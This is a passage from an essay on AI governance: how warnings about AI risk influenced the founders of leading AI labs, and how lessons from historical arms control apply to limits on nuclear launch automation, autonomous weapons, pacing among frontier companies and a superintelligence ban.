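In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning since the early 2000s that AI might kill everyone, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things a person can.) Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. The remark was also a jab at a prominent opponent, which makes it somewhat weaker evidence.

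A private email from May 2015, seven months before OpenAI's launch, is stronger evidence. In it, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought almost certainly not. He therefore thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public years later in litigation between the two men. It shows the move from warning about AI to building it as it happened, but Altman was writing to a possible backer who was known to fear Google's AI, so he had good reason to put it that way. Musk had been calling AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons since 2014.

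Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Amodei's account of founding Anthropic resembles Altman's email but adds a method for reducing the risk. He reasoned that the size of the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so a careful company could lower it by setting standards that rivals would have to match to attract staff and customers. He calls this a race to the top, but concedes that it works best for the company in the lead and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is then running two races and drawing others into both, which is a bad trade-off if even its best practices fall short.

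The warnings did persuade people, including, by their own account, the founders of several leading companies. These founders accepted that superintelligence was possible and dangerous, but they also believed that somebody would build it regardless. The Joint Chiefs told Truman something similar about the hydrogen bomb, although in 2015 very few people with money were trying to build superintelligence.

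It is much less clear how much the warnings sped up AI development. Google set up its own AI laboratory in 2011 for ordinary commercial reasons, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Faster chips and more data would have drawn in companies whether or not anyone had written about extinction. But OpenAI committed most heavily to making language models larger, and the success of ChatGPT in late 2022 pushed Google and others to hurry. Without the warnings, OpenAI might not have existed and the race might have started a few years later. It might also have been led by executives who had never thought about losing control of AI and would have had less reason to pause their training in the summer of 2026.

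## Which AI decisions resemble the cases where persuasion worked

People who worry about AI are asking for very different limits. A promise that a human will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons would hardly affect the industry, while a ban on superintelligence would stop several companies from building what they set out to build. Governments have kept some past limits on weapons and refused or broken others, and studies of those limits give a rough idea of which AI limits governments might adopt and keep.

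### What successful limits had in common

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) reviews attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Hindu bans on poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. It counts an attempt as successful if states actually showed restraint, whether or not anyone signed a treaty. Five conditions summarize most of its findings.

The most important condition is that the weapon has little military value compared with the harm it does. Popes banned using crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but a crossbow let a barely trained commoner kill a knight, and armies were using them widely by the end of the twelfth century. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but states keep them because they are also far more useful.

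A limit also needs a clear line that armed forces can keep to. Germany and Britain entered the Second World War hoping to spare each other's cities, and for a while they attacked only military targets. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the Blitz followed. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), use this case to show that a rule is fragile if a pilot can break it by mistake.

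It helps if few governments have to agree. American and Soviet negotiators could manage complicated missile treaties because only two parties were involved. Each government must also be able to check on the others, through inspectors or its own satellites, and must expect its rivals to hold back too. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other.

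The review probably makes arms control look more successful than it is. Its summary lists 44 attempts and describes only six as failed or unsuccessful, but it can't include all the weapons that governments never tried to limit. It also rates the Biological Weapons Convention as generally successful "with some exceptions", which is generous because the Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start.

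### When a weapon looks like a civilian product

Nearly every weapon has a related civilian technology, so negotiators have to limit the weapon without banning the civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that how hard this is depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on its integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

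Warships are easy to recognise by their guns and armour, so the 1922 naval treaty needed no inspectors. A uranium enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material with the same machines, so inspectors have to go inside to check which it is making. States accept these inspections because nuclear technology is kept apart from most other activities, so an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

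Arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Governments then need intrusive inspections to catch cheating, but those inspections would expose too many other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone". Satellite technology was in the dead zone by the late 1970s, since a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a full ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that the information disclosed by inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

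A technology can also become easier to control. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger and distinct from them. American negotiators then stopped demanding inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges", because military AI will look like civilian AI and both will be everywhere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) applies the same theory and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Fujimoto and Benz see a close parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which is the only treaty governments have concluded in the dead zone and has no means of verification.

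The theory's account of inspections is persuasive, but the evidence for the dead zone is thin. It consists of five cases, and in one of them, motor vehicles, there is no sign that governments ever considered a limit. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that only improve other weapons. Most military AI is of this kind, so their conclusion about AI is an extrapolation.

Vaynman and Volpe count anti-satellite weapons as a failure of arms control because the superpowers never signed an agreement, while Scharre and Lamberth count them as a success because both superpowers largely held back anyway. A dead zone may therefore be more likely to prevent a treaty than to stop states from holding back.

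### Four requests about AI

The ratings below are judgements about how well each request meets the five conditions at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Humans in control of nuclear launch | Limits on autonomous weapons | Pacing among frontier AI companies | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value compared with harm | Favourable | Unfavourable | Mixed | Unfavourable |
| Clear line | Mixed | Mixed | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |
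| Few actors | Favourable | Unfavourable | Favourable | Mixed |
| Ability to verify | Unfavourable | Unfavourable | Mixed | Mixed |
| Restraint expected from rivals | Mixed | Unfavourable | Mixed | Unfavourable |

**Nuclear launch.** Leaders give up little by keeping a human in charge, since few want a machine that could start a war by mistake. Only the nine nuclear-armed states have to agree. The rule is simple, but it doesn't settle how far the human may rely on an AI system's warning or advice. Lamberth and Scharre think a rival probably couldn't observe whether a government was following the rule.

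The American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, but experts disagree about the other nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" launch system as a precedent. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) reports that negotiators removed all language about AI from the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference's draft document. Still, a government that fears an accidental war has reason to keep a human in charge whatever its rivals do, so the lack of verification matters less here than for other AI decisions.

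**Autonomous weapons.** Armies at war want autonomous weapons, dozens of countries could build them, and Russia and the United States resisted binding rules in Geneva. A government could also pass an inspection and then update its weapons' software. Lamberth and Scharre suggest a clearer rule banning all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous, because outsiders can see a drone's size and weapons. But armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones. Vaynman and Volpe place drones in the dead zone from 2006, whereas Lamberth and Scharre think governments might still agree to limit particular military uses of AI.

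**Pacing.** A company that slows down loses time and revenue but keeps its technology, and it may avoid an accident with its own models. Only a handful of companies have to take part. But they have no agreed measure of progress, as the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity showed, and outside evaluators can check only what a company lets them see. The heads of the leading American companies have endorsed pacing, but they can't speak for Chinese companies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) also argues that military demand would keep driving AI forward even if companies agreed to slow down, and that commercial competition would do so even if governments agreed.

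**A ban on superintelligence.** Governments and investors expect enormous gains from more capable AI, and critics of the American bill say its definition covers systems already in use. Few companies could build superintelligence today, but a permanent ban would have to remain effective as training gets cheaper. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) accepts that AI has no obvious equivalent of the particles that reveal uranium enrichment. He still thinks verification could become manageable if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods early.

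President Trump has talked about leading China in AI, which gives Beijing little reason to expect American restraint. But Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so Americans may be too pessimistic about China.

The sharpest disagreement is over what superintelligence would be worth to the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could end with nobody, including the winner, in control of the system. A leader who believed this would see little military value in winning. Convincing leaders of this would therefore improve the prospects of a ban more than better wording would. The Red Cross helped the landmine campaign in a similar way, by persuading officers that mines were nearly useless.

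A general slowdown or ban on training would avoid part of the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. It would cover both military and civilian models, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. But inspectors could still see military and commercial secrets in the data centres, and governments would have to give up civilian benefits, which most arms control treaties have let them keep.

Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because the conditions don't matter equally. Scharre and Lamberth report that two earlier scholars, Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof, agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor. By that standard, human control of nuclear launch is the closest match to past successes, followed by pacing. But persuasion may also be needed least for nuclear launch, since governments can already see that they give up little. It could make more difference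 to pacing, where several conditions depend on what executives believe about the danger and about one another.

### For and against learning from nuclear history

Many proposals for governing AI borrow from nuclear arms control. Sam Altman, for example, has suggested an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the lessons don't require the two technologies to be alike. Nuclear history provides ideas such as deterrence and stability, and it shows that governments once seriously considered very ambitious plans. It also provides warnings. In one of the works she reviewed, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 plan for international control because it seemed designed to preserve American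 dominance. Chinese leaders could say the same of an American proposal to slow AI down while American companies are ahead.

Nuclear history also suggests that a dangerous technology need not spread as widely as leaders fear. Vermeer (2024) recalls in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that President Kennedy feared 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

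Hatz objects that nuclear history is a single case, and that nobody can rerun it to see which policies mattered. Scharre and Lamberth prefer a comparison with the weapons that came out of industrialisation instead. Leading military powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on these weapons. They tried to restrict particular uses of chemistry and engines, such as gas shells and submarine attacks, but not to stop industrialisation itself. That comparison favours narrow limits on military AI over a general slowdown.

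Other technologies have had each of the features that critics of the nuclear comparison also say make AI different: companies profit from it, its software changes quickly, nobody has agreed where the danger begins, and most of the harm is still a forecast.

The chemical industry was profitable and widespread when governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but governments still agreed to intrusive ones. So profit doesn't rule out control. But the critics are mostly right that AI is different, because chemical companies made their money from products other than nerve gas, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrict the product that AI companies sell.

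The obvious precedent for software is encryption, which also runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) treats export controls on encryption as an example of poor regulation to avoid. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption while free programs spread across the internet, and in 2000 it dropped most of the restrictions. A finished AI model is just as easy to copy, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The precedent is therefore a warning against waiting until a dangerous model exists.

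Negotiators have also had to invent thresholds before. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if they meet conditions on weight, targeting and self-destruction. Scharre and Lamberth think governments can agree on such details for weapons that already exist, but are unlikely to predict the right ones for new weapons. They suggest defining a new weapon by its purpose, as the ban on blinding lasers did. That is harder with AI models, whose abilities often become clear only after training. This is less of a problem for pacing because companies could revise their limits as they learn.

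The weakest objection is that the harm from AI is only forecast. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they have no experience of it. But governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit and on the seabed before anyone had put them there, and the 1946 plan failed even though everybody had seen what happened to Hiroshima. A more common problem is that forecasts are wrong about the details. The delegates who banned gas shells in 1899 were right about the danger, but their ban did not technically cover the canisters from which Germany released chlorine at Ypres in 1915.

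### A few companies, scarce chips and worried developers

Some features of AI make restraint easier than it was for earlier weapons. Only a few rich companies can afford to train the most advanced AI, whereas more than 50 countries had produced landmines. Those companies also depend on chips that few factories can make. Lamberth and Scharre describe how, in October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made in other countries, which it could restrict because the factories relied on American equipment.

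This advantage may not last. Between 2012 and 2021, the computing power needed to reach a given level on a standard image recognition test halved every nine months. If the most capable models followed the same trend, three years would bring four halvings:

2^4 = 16

A training run that now needs 16,000 chips would then need 1,000. A legal limit on the size of training runs would have to keep falling to prevent the same capabilities. Controlling chips would also do little to enforce two of the four requests, because a model needs far less computing power to run than to train. An army could put a small trained model in a drone or a warning system.

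The other advantage is that many developers are alarmed too. Shaw and colleagues helped organise a meeting in April 2026 at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. The meeting brought together more than 100 people from governments, universities and the AI industry to discuss nuclear and biological risks, and several leading AI companies have endorsed continuing the process. Shaw and colleagues argue that this work should happen before military planners depend on AI, because restraint becomes harder after that.

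The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb were alarmed too, but Truman had others willing to build it. Alarmed AI executives have more power than those scientists did because they can delay their own companies' models, though a government that wants the technology can still turn to a willing competitor.
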